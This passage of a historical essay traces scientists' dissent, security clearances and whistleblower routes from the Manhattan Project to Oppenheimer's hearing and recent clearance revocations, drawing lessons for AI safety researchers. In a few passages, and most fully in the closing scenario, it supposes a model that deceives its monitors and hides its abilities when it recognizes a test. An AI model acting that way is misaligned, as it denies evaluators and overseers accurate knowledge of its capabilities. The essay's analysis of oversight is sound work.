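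People whom Groves thought he could do without fared worse. Rossi Lomanitz, a young left-wing physicist at Berkeley, lost his draft deferment in 1943 and ended up in the Army. In October 1942, Groves drafted a letter that would have had Szilard interned as an enemy alien, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson refused to sign it. Szilard kept his job, but Groves had him watched (Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*).

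This flexibility also let in a Soviet spy, Klaus Fuchs, whom Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton, Einstein, and the Bomb* lists among the foreign-born scientists at Los Alamos. Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with a British team, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. A citizens-only rule would have kept him out, but it would also have excluded Fermi and still admitted Theodore Hall, a New Yorker who spied for the Soviets from the same laboratory.

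### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley, including Bethe, Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb would get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released would heat the air nearby. If each newly heated region produced more energy than it lost, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

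Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory and was on holiday there. They concluded that they needed more experiments to rule out the danger, Physics Today recounts. According to Nautilus, Bethe told an interviewer in 1982 that he had never believed in the danger and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

The fullest version of the argument is LA-602, a secret report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated August 1946, a year after the first test. Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released it. The three physicists compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would react practically whenever they touched,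 that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and that all of this energy would stay where it was produced.

The losses occur because hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, which give it off as radiation. Air is transparent to that radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next region. LA-602 found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains.

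No bomb could have produced that temperature over a large enough volume. The heated sphere would need a radius of tens of meters, or the particles needed to sustain the reaction would escape. By the report's method, heating that much air would take the complete fission of roughly a million kilograms of bomb material, while the Nagasaki bomb fissioned about one kilogram. Radiation escaping a fireball that big would also collide with electrons and carry off still more of their energy.

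According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the writer Pearl Buck reported in a 1959 article that Compton had approved the test after calculating that the risk was slightly below one in three million. Other accounts put the risk at three in a million, ten times higher. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number and points out that LA-602 contains no probability.

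The scientists had influence here. They raised the problem themselves, took it to a senior manager within days and had the means to study it. But they never had to ask Groves to cancel anything, because their answer was reassuring. We don't know what he would have done if it had been ambiguous, during a war in which Germany was supposedly building its own bomb. The evidence before the first test was also weaker than the later report, LA-602, might suggest. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater before the test, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. LA-602 ends by calling further work highly desirable. The government kept it classified until 1973, so for 27 years physicists without access couldn't check its reasoning about a danger to everyone on Earth.

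### Feynman at Oak Ridge

Secrecy nearly caused an accident at Oak Ridge, where plants were concentrating uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. The reaction keeps going when each fission causes, on average, at least one more, a condition called criticality. Plant managers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller quantities were safe.

The Army had decided that Oak Ridge staff handling uranium in solution didn't need to know how a chain reaction worked, so they didn't know how water affects one. Hydrogen in water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are hundreds of times more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235. A bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal goes critical at about 50 kilograms, while less than one kilogram can be enough when the uranium is dissolved in water and surrounded by more water. The solution wouldn't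 explode like a bomb, but the burst of radiation could kill the people standing next to it.

Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, noticed the danger during a visit in the last year of the war. Oppenheimer then sent Richard Feynman, who was in his twenties, to explain it. As Feynman recalled in a lecture thirty years later, Oppenheimer told him to say, if the officers objected, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there understood the problem. The officers talked it over for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman explained how neutrons behave, and the engineers redesigned their equipment.

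Feynman may have embellished the details, since he liked a good story and was the hero of this one. But the physics is sound, and his account shows why he succeeded. He could name a specific flaw and suggest a fix, and he had the backing of a laboratory that could refuse to vouch for the plant. The fix also helped Groves get what he wanted, since an accident would have delayed the uranium. No one on the plant's own staff could have done this, because they lacked the information needed to recognize the danger.

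Experts were not always safe even when they knew the danger. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core at Los Alamos to measure how close it came to criticality as the bricks reflected neutrons back into it. He was working alone at night, against the safety rules. He dropped a brick onto the stack and died 25 days later.

Nine months later, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same core, lowering a hollow beryllium shell over it and using the blade of a screwdriver to keep the two halves of the shell apart. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. Fermi had reportedly warned him that he would be dead within a year if he kept working that way. Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand only after Slotin's death, and then ran them by remote control. Both men had access to the physics, but Los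 Alamos lacked someone with the authority and the will to stop a respected colleague from taking a risk he understood.

### Who read the scientists' advice on using the bomb

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise him and President Truman on atomic policy. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence formed its scientific panel, which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes as the link between the scientists and the policymakers. On 1 June the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton briefed his staff in Chicago the next day, so most of them began to organize only after the committee had settled on a recommendation.

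Seven Chicago scientists under James Franck, a Nobel laureate, finished their response, *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), on 11 June. They argued that the country couldn't keep its lead by secrecy, because foreign physicists already understood the basic science. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. They feared that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries distrust any American proposal to ban the weapon, so they suggested first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

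Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June with a note that raised doubts about its recommendations but urged him to study it. Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, referred it to the scientific panel, on which Compton himself sat. Four days later the panel answered that it could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war. It also recommended that the government tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it (Atomic Archive, *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, 1945). The panel was poorly placed to judge whether Japan would surrender without a bombing. Oppenheimer later admitted, "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan." He and his colleagues were cleared for the bomb's most sensitive secrets but had no official need to know about intercepted Japanese cables.

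The scientists were also far from unanimous. In July, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the Chicago laboratory's director, to poll the staff. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
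| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and don't use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

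The poll's result depends on what the 69 people who chose a "military demonstration in Japan" meant, which could have been bombing a small military target or destroying a city. Kenneth Nichols, the colonel under Groves who forwarded the results, added their votes to the first option and later wrote that 61% favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Adding them to the third option instead shows that 72% wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use. Both sums are correct, but officials in Washington received Nichols's version.

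Szilard was meanwhile trying to reach Truman directly. His first petition, dated 3 July, asked the president to rule out using atomic bombs in that phase of the war. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945) shows that it got 59 signatures in Chicago. The next day he sent copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. He wrote in the cover letter that people blamed ordinary Germans for staying silent about Nazi crimes, and that scientists on the project would have less excuse (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). That same day, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser, looking for evidence to use against Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*).

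Szilard softened his demand to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (17 July 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others signed it. Another 67 people signed a separate version at Oak Ridge, and Gest counts about 150 signers altogether. Nobody at Los Alamos signed, because Oppenheimer talked Teller out of circulating the petition there.

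Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the White House, but colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. He gave it to Compton on 19 July in an envelope marked for the person who opened the president's mail. It then passed through Nichols and Groves, who kept it for about a week. By the time it reached Stimson's office, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, the Army had already issued the order to drop the bomb.

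| Document | Who received it, and when | How far up it got |
|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, 11 June | Stimson's office, 12 June; scientific panel, by 16 June; Interim Committee heard of it, 21 June | Harrison summarized its arguments for Stimson on 26 June |
| Chicago poll, July | Compton, then Nichols, who sent the results to Groves on 25 July | No record that Truman saw it |
| Szilard's petition, 17 July | Compton, 19 July; Groves, 25 July; Stimson's office, 1 August | Stimson's staff filed it; Truman never received it |

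The committee's secretary, Gordon Arneson, explained in a 1946 memo why the petition had stopped there. He wrote that the "proper authorities" had already settled whether to use the bomb, and that the scientists had been able to express their views through the panel. Truman was also abroad. The panel did give scientists a way to express their views, but a limited one. Its four members had held the opposite view from the petitioners, and one of them had talked a colleague out of collecting signatures.

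The Chicago scientists also had little bargaining power. They had finished most of their part of the work by 1945, and the plutonium came from a plant at Hanford in Washington state. They had time to think about the bomb partly because the project no longer depended on them. The signers may also have put their careers at risk. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the final petition, found two later lists in the government's files that rated the signers "Important" or "Not Important" and gave the dates when many had left the project. He concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible but hard to prove.

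One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, did resign on principle before the bombs were ready. He was a Pole who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, and he had joined because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, and he asked to leave. American security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, much of which he disproved. They let him go that December on condition that he not tell his colleagues why, so his reasons were not available for them to discuss. He said he was worried about his wife in Poland, and published his full account only in 1985.

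### Was it the scientists' decision to make?

An obvious objection is that nobody had asked the scientists to make policy. Truman answered to voters, while Szilard had the support only of his colleagues. The scientists partly agreed. Franck and colleagues wrote that they did not presume to speak authoritatively on national and international policy, and the scientific panel claimed no special competence in political or military questions. They knew little about Japan's government or the casualties that commanders expected from an invasion, so a veto based on their expertise in physics would have covered matters in which they were not experts.

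But the petition asked the president to decide, and his right to the last word doesn't explain why Groves should control what he read first. The Franck group also had an unusual reason for speaking up about policy. They saw themselves as among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger while the rest of mankind did not. In peacetime, newspapers and members of Congress might have raised the same objections, but secrecy had left almost nobody else able to do so.

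Even so, prompt delivery probably wouldn't have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima. Gest himself thinks the project had too much momentum by then, and Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, also failed to change the decision, although his memo of 27 June urging a warning reached Stimson within a day or so. Officials did accept one idea that was popular among the scientists, telling Stalin about the bomb before using it. The committee endorsed this on 21 June because its members hoped it would help postwar cooperation. At Potsdam in July, Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin but didn't say it was atomic.

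AI safety researchers may find it harder than the Manhattan Project's physicists did to separate technical advice from policy. The physicists could assess whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere without addressing the policy question of whether to bomb a city. A warning that a new model may be deceiving its monitors is technical, but acting on it could mean pausing the project while a rival catches up. Officials could then treat the safety team's conclusion as a view on national strategy and set it aside for the reason Arneson recorded in his memo, that the proper authorities had already decided.

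### The campaign of 1945–46

After the war, many of the same scientists had much more influence. The bombings had revealed the project's existence, and in August 1945 the government published an official account of the physics. Scientists could return to universities, and reporters and senators wanted to hear from them. They still couldn't reveal design secrets, but they didn't need to in order to argue about who should control atomic energy.

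The War Department had drafted a bill on that question, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. It would have created a part-time commission with wide powers over research, allowed military officers to serve on it, and set heavy penalties for breaking its secrecy rules. May's committee held a single day of hearings. Scientists in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos protested, and the committee reopened the hearings for a day so that Szilard and others could testify. But Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, the best-connected insiders, had urged Congress to pass the bill quickly.

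The protesters formed local associations and then a national federation, now the Federation of American Scientists. Most members of the movement had worked on the Manhattan Project, according to Drueding's *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004). The protesters briefed members of Congress, wrote articles and gave talks around the country. They backed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon that put atomic energy under a full-time civilian commission.

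They also tried to make their wartime warnings public. In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, the Franck Report's main drafter, asked the Army to declassify it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, shows that the censors agreed but removed or altered several passages first. Some changes hid technical hints, such as references to thorium, but others were plainly political. The censors struck out a sentence saying that unannounced use of the bomb might make other nations see the United States as a new Germany, and historians couldn't read it until Wellerstein deciphered it in 2014. The edited report appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 1946. Szilard also tried to make his petition public, but the government didn't release it until 1958, although it contained no technical secrets. An officer told him that Groves probably wanted it kept secret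 because readers might conclude there had been dissension within the project.

Truman dropped his support for the Army's May-Johnson bill and signed a version of McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946. The scientists were only partly responsible, since some of Truman's advisers disliked the May-Johnson bill and McMahon had his own ambitions for the subject. But the scientists gave the opposition much of its expertise and publicity, and without them Congress might well have passed the May-Johnson bill before most people had heard of it.

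The scientists' movement won civilian control but not openness. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, senators working on McMahon's bill gave the military a formal liaison committee and tightened the secrecy provisions. The final law created the "born secret" category of nuclear information, required FBI investigations of people who would have access to it, and allowed the death penalty for disclosing it with intent to harm the United States. A scientist who wanted to work on nuclear weapons or advise the government about them now needed a clearance from the civilian commission the movement had campaigned for, and in 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's.

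## Oppenheimer's lost clearance and the position of cleared dissenters

After the war, J. Robert Oppenheimer had more official influence than almost any other American scientist. From 1947 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers who advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the nuclear weapons program. In 1949 the committee opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The AEC suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953 and revoked it the following June, though it officially gave other reasons. A dissenter in a classified AI project would have more legal protection than he did, but officials would still control the clearance her job depended on.

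### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the AEC asked its General Advisory Committee whether to respond with an all-out effort to build the "super". This bomb would use a fission explosion to set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the project a better than even chance of success within five years, but warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. Because deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding more, only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its power.

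All eight members present opposed an all-out effort but disagreed about whether to rule the weapon out for good. Oppenheimer and five others wrote that the United States should never build it, because it might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets used the new weapon. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon evil "in any light" but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect any test that broke the pledge. The whole committee asked the government to declassify enough about the weapon to explain its policy to the public.

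Three of the five AEC commissioners also opposed the crash program. President Truman overruled them and announced in January 1950 that work would go ahead. According to *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer then offered to resign as the committee's chairman, but the AEC's chairman refused, so Oppenheimer went on advising a program he had opposed. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, which Oppenheimer supported, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The committee's technical forecast had been sound and, unlike Szilard's 1945 petition, had reached the decision-makers in time.

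### The charges

In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets while they investigated. Lewis Strauss, who as a commissioner in 1949 had wanted the hydrogen bomb, now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he gave Oppenheimer one evening to choose between resigning and a hearing. Oppenheimer replied that resigning would mean agreeing that he was unfit to serve the government.

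The letter of charges came from Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, who was the officer who had forwarded the Chicago scientists' poll in 1945. Most of the charges in the letter, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953), were old. Oppenheimer's wife, a former girlfriend and several friends had been Communists, and he had joined or supported left-wing groups. The most serious charge concerned Haakon Chevalier, a friend who had told him during the war that a contact could pass technical information to the Soviet consulate. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report the approach and then lied about it to protect Chevalier.

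Nichols also charged Oppenheimer with opposing the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds, and with persuading other scientists not to work on it. Nichols accused him of leaving his "proper role as an adviser" by having the committee's reports sent to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against the project. Those staff had clearances and worked on nuclear weapons. A safety team on a secret AI project could face the same complaint for sending the project's engineers a memo arguing against the next training run, even if no outsider saw it.

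Officials already knew about most of Oppenheimer's associations when Groves cleared him in 1943, and the AEC cleared him again in 1947. By 1953 the government needed him less, since it had a working hydrogen bomb and other physicists to improve it.

### The hearing and the votes

A three-man board under Gordon Gray, a university president, heard the case over nearly four weeks in April and May 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) considered the hearing just because Oppenheimer had four lawyers who could cross-examine every witness. But the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, had a clearance and went through the FBI file with the board beforehand. Oppenheimer's lead lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance and had to leave the room during classified testimony. The FBI also eavesdropped on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and sent reports to Strauss. The commissioners later refused to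 hear oral argument. In June they published the 992-page transcript, although, according to the Federation of American Scientists at the time, the board had assured witnesses that the AEC would not release anything.

The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, then voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. Gray and Thomas Morgan, an industrialist, cited his associations, his lack of candor and his susceptibility to influence. They also found his conduct on the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing", according to TIME's *A Matter of Character*. They worried that he had used his standing as a scientist to sway decisions that were not really technical. Ward Evans, a chemist and the board's only scientist, dissented and wrote that Oppenheimer had not hindered work on the hydrogen bomb.

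The commissioners voted 4–1 against him on 29 June. Strauss and two colleagues dropped his advice on the hydrogen bomb as a ground, writing that he had been entitled to his opinion. They relied on defects of character and on continuing contact with Communists, including dinner with Chevalier in Paris in December 1953. Their best evidence was the wartime lie. But although they no longer treated the advice as an offense, one of their six examples of dishonesty was his account of how his committee had reached it in 1949. Oppenheimer had told the board that the committee was surprisingly unanimous, even though the absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written to him beforehand that he could not conclude the country should hold back.

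Thomas Murray voted with the majority and went further, calling Oppenheimer disloyal. But he insisted that sincere moral opposition to a policy need not make anyone a security risk, and that the government cannot command a citizen's enthusiasm. Henry Smyth, a physicist who had written the official account of the bomb project in 1945, dissented. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Smyth (1954) argued that the only proper question was whether Oppenheimer would reveal secrets. Investigators had watched Oppenheimer for much of eleven years without finding that he had ever done so. Smyth called the lie about Chevalier inexcusable but thought the other evidence thin.

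The majority had a reasonable case on the lie, which had hampered a wartime espionage inquiry, but it is harder to explain why they needed a verdict. Oppenheimer was only a consultant by then, and his contract was due to expire on 30 June, the day after the vote. One commissioner who voted against him discussed the suggestion that the AEC let the contract lapse. That would also have ended Oppenheimer's access, but without damaging his standing in public arguments about nuclear weapons.

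### What other advisers learned from it

The council of the American Physical Society, whose president was Hans Bethe, warned that if advice could later count against the person who gave it, other government advisers might offer what was "politically safe rather than technically valid". Physics Today printed the statement in July 1954 and added that most of the scientific staff at Los Alamos had publicly supported Oppenheimer. Jaeggli's *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name* describes the petition they organized there.

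Nobody can count the warnings that scientists kept to themselves after the case. It didn't drive out every independent scientist. Bethe went on advising presidents and helped prepare the way for a nuclear test ban. Oppenheimer remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and could lecture and publish on anything that wasn't secret, but he never worked for the government on weapons again. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the AEC had followed a flawed process that broke the agency's own rules.

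Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, lost his access for speaking in public. He had argued with his superiors for years about nuclear tests. In 1961 he sent a note to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, who told him in front of colleagues to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov kept his job. In 1968 he wrote an essay calling for cooperation with the West and freedom of thought at home. The essay contained no weapons secrets. It circulated in typescript, and *The New York Times* printed it in July. His superiors barred him from the secret weapons laboratory that summer without a hearing, and the next year he took a lower-paid post at a physics institute in Moscow. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, and the government banished him to the closed city of Gorky in 1980.

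The Soviet state punished Sakharov far more severely than the AEC punished Oppenheimer, but it tolerated his private objections while it needed him. The AEC's charges against Oppenheimer covered advice he had given in secret, at the government's request. A researcher could therefore follow every secrecy rule and still have her advice cited against her.

### Appealing against a revocation today

An employee who loses a clearance now has rights set out in Executive Order 12968. The agency must explain its reasons in writing, in as much detail as national security allows, and, if she asks, give her the documents behind them, within the same limits. She can hire a lawyer at her own expense, reply in writing and appear in person before an official. She can make a final appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. Employees of government contractors,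 who would include most people at a softly nationalized AI company, generally get a hearing before an administrative judge. But the head of an agency can withhold any of these procedures by certifying that providing it would damage national security, and that decision is final.

The courts offer little more protection. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base who lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not decide whether the denial was justified, because nobody has a right to a clearance and Congress had not clearly authorized such a review. The justices described a clearance as a prediction about how a person will behave, which outsiders are badly placed to second-guess. A few months later, the court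 left room for constitutional claims by a fired CIA employee, and judges have disagreed since then about how far that exception reaches.

The government has real reasons for wanting this discretion. It can't take back a revealed secret, so officials want to act on a doubt before they have proof. Explaining the doubt in open court might expose an informant or a wiretap. The Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* reports that, in its 2026 appeals, the administration also argued that the Constitution gives the president control over access to secrets and that judges have no standard for testing his predictions. These arguments are strongest when the agency has investigated one person and made a judgement about her, and much weaker when it has done neither.

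### Publishing after leaving

Leaving the project would not restore a researcher's freedom to write about it. Frank Snepp, a CIA officer in Saigon, published a book in 1977 about the agency's chaotic departure from Vietnam. He had signed an agreement to submit his writing for approval but didn't submit the book. The government sued him without claiming that the book contained anything classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, without hearing oral argument, that he must hand over all his earnings from the book, about $140,000.

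The offense was publishing without first submitting the work for review. Officials defend the requirement by arguing that an author may not recognize which details would help an enemy. For an AI researcher, the practical problem is delay. If she had worked on monitoring inside a classified project and later wrote a general paper on monitoring at a university, she might have to submit it for review before publishing. Reviews can take months, and a model can go out of date within a year. She could challenge a deletion in court, but the judge would decide only whether the passage was properly classified, not whether the public needed it.

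### Reporting a danger inside the system

Cleared employees can report wrongdoing to an inspector general, the internal watchdog that most large agencies have. A 1998 law also gives employees of intelligence agencies a route to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an "urgent concern" appears credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee can still approach the committees after telling the agency and following its instructions for protecting classified information.

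An intelligence officer used this route in 2019 to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back. Congress found out because the inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed. Under public pressure, the White House released a record of the two presidents' phone call, and the House impeached Trump that December. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April, and in January 2025 he dismissed about 17 other inspectors general across the government. The route can work, but it depends on officials whom the president can remove.

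Federal law forbids agency officials to revoke a clearance as punishment for a lawful report. An employee who suspects retaliation can appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case. The agency can restore her clearance and pay up to $300,000 in damages. But the panel can only recommend a remedy, and she can't sue over the merits of the decision. She also can't do classified work during the appeal, so a project could keep her off a model for its whole useful life even if she eventually won.

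### Revocations since 2025

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has taken clearances from dozens of critics and former officials, often without the usual process. Trump began on his first day back in office with about 50 people, nearly all of them former intelligence officials who had signed a letter during the 2020 campaign. In March he ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of people including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). In August 2025 the director of national intelligence announced 37 more revocations on X. Harry Hannah, one of the 37, had worked in intelligence for 41 years and learned from a friend that he had lost his clearance. In *Purged by Tweet* (2026), Hannah writes that a year later he still didn't know what he had supposedly done wrong. He believes the purpose was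 to frighten people still in government into silence.

The closest parallel to an AI safety researcher is Christopher Krebs, who ran the federal cybersecurity agency in Trump's first term. Trump fired him in November 2020, after the agency had called that month's election secure. In April 2025 Trump signed an order revoking Krebs's clearance and directing the attorney general to investigate his time in office. The order also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs then worked, pending a review. Krebs resigned from the company a week later to fight the order.

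SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances, so it could carry on without them. An AI company whose core team worked on classified models would depend on its clearances, which would give it a strong reason to avoid employing known critics and to discourage its own researchers from contradicting the president about a technical finding.

Trump also suspended clearances at law firms that had worked for his opponents. Four firms sued, and four district judges ruled for them in May and June 2025, as the Department of Justice (2026) sets out in its appeal. The administration moved to drop the appeal in March 2026 but changed its mind the next day, according to *Judicial Constraint of President’s Security Clearance Authority Affirmed*, published by The Steady State, a group of former national-security officials.

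The most important case for cleared dissenters is that of Mark Zaid, a lawyer on the March list who represents government whistleblowers, including one in the Ukraine affair. He had held a clearance for more than two decades and needs to see classified material to advise clients from the intelligence agencies, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali barred the government from applying the order to him. AP's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025) reports that the ruling did not cover the 14 other people the order targeted.

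The appeals court heard both disputes on 14 May 2026. Zaid's lawyer said his client had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal, according to Law&Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*. In the law-firm case, the government's lawyer argued that courts could not review a revocation, whatever the motive. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that he accepted this would hold even if a president had acted because of someone's race or religion, or because the person had refused to pay a $1 million bribe. He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new laws, according to Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. None of these would come in time to help a researcher whose warning concerned next month's training run. The court had not ruled by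 June, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief supporting Zaid.

Rulings in other appeals courts have been mixed for dissenters. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Seventh Circuit cited *Egan* in rejecting a former Homeland Security employee's claim that officials had stalled his clearance in retaliation for a discrimination complaint. In July the Fourth Circuit ruled for intelligence officers whose agencies wanted to dismiss them over temporary work on diversity programs. Law&Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* reports that the court required the agencies to follow their own rules on reassignment and appeal, even when the order came from the top. That case was about jobs rather than clearances, but it suggests that a dissenter has a better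 chance of showing that an agency broke its procedures than of persuading a judge that she deserves to be trusted.

### A model that deceives its evaluators

Suppose a safety researcher in California discovers that a new model hides its abilities when it recognizes a test. Her managers want to go ahead anyway. Whom she may tell depends heavily on who runs the project:

| Whom she might tell | Private company | Classified federal project |
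|---|---|---|
| A colleague | Yes, within company rules | Only someone with a clearance and a need to know |
| A government watchdog | Yes, the state attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, the inspector general, by secure means |
| Congress | Probably, as a federal authority | Yes, by the routes the law sets out |
| Her own lawyer | Yes | Secrets only if the lawyer is cleared and the agency agrees |
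| An outside expert or a journalist | Not without permission; she risks dismissal or a lawsuit | No; she risks prison |

At the private company, her main protection is California's SB 53, which covers her report if she has reasonable cause to believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and keep her updated on their response to her report.

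Her finding that a model hides its abilities is worrying, but it may not meet that standard because she might struggle to connect it to a specific danger of 50 deaths. The company has to report deception to the state only if the model uses it to undermine the company's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. It need not report deception found in tests designed to provoke it, which is where researchers usually look. SB 53's special protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed the same thing would have to rely on more general laws.

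The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former staff who told Congress, a federal agency or a manager about a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Employees who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not make staff sign these rights away.

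If the government took over the laboratory, SB 53 would no longer be much use to her. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the state attorney general would have no clearance to hear the details. She could go to the inspector general, but whether her complaint counted as an urgent concern would depend on how she described the problem. The intelligence agencies' definition of the term includes serious problems in running a program and false statements to Congress, but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. Her complaint would probably qualify if it said that the project had told Congress the model passed its tests when she had evidence that the model was faking them, but it might not if it said that the project should stop training until someone understood the deception.

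She would also want legal advice before choosing her words, and few lawyers have both the clearance and the experience to give it. Revoking Zaid's clearance would have made it harder for someone in her position to find such a lawyer.

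## Nuclear weapon safety engineers at Sandia, 1961–1991

Oppenheimer lost his clearance after giving unwelcome advice, but a group of engineers at Sandia who spent decades warning that American hydrogen bombs could go off by accident kept theirs and eventually got most of what they wanted. Sandia is a government-owned laboratory in Albuquerque, New Mexico, that designs the switches, fuzes and other non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons. The engineers had access to the weapons and worked for a laboratory that built them, but the armed forces held the finished weapons and decided how to use them. A safety team inside a classified AI project could find itself in a similar position. Sandia had a design that largely solved the problem by 1972, but almost half the stockpile still lacked it at the start of 1990.

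### The switch that held at Goldsboro

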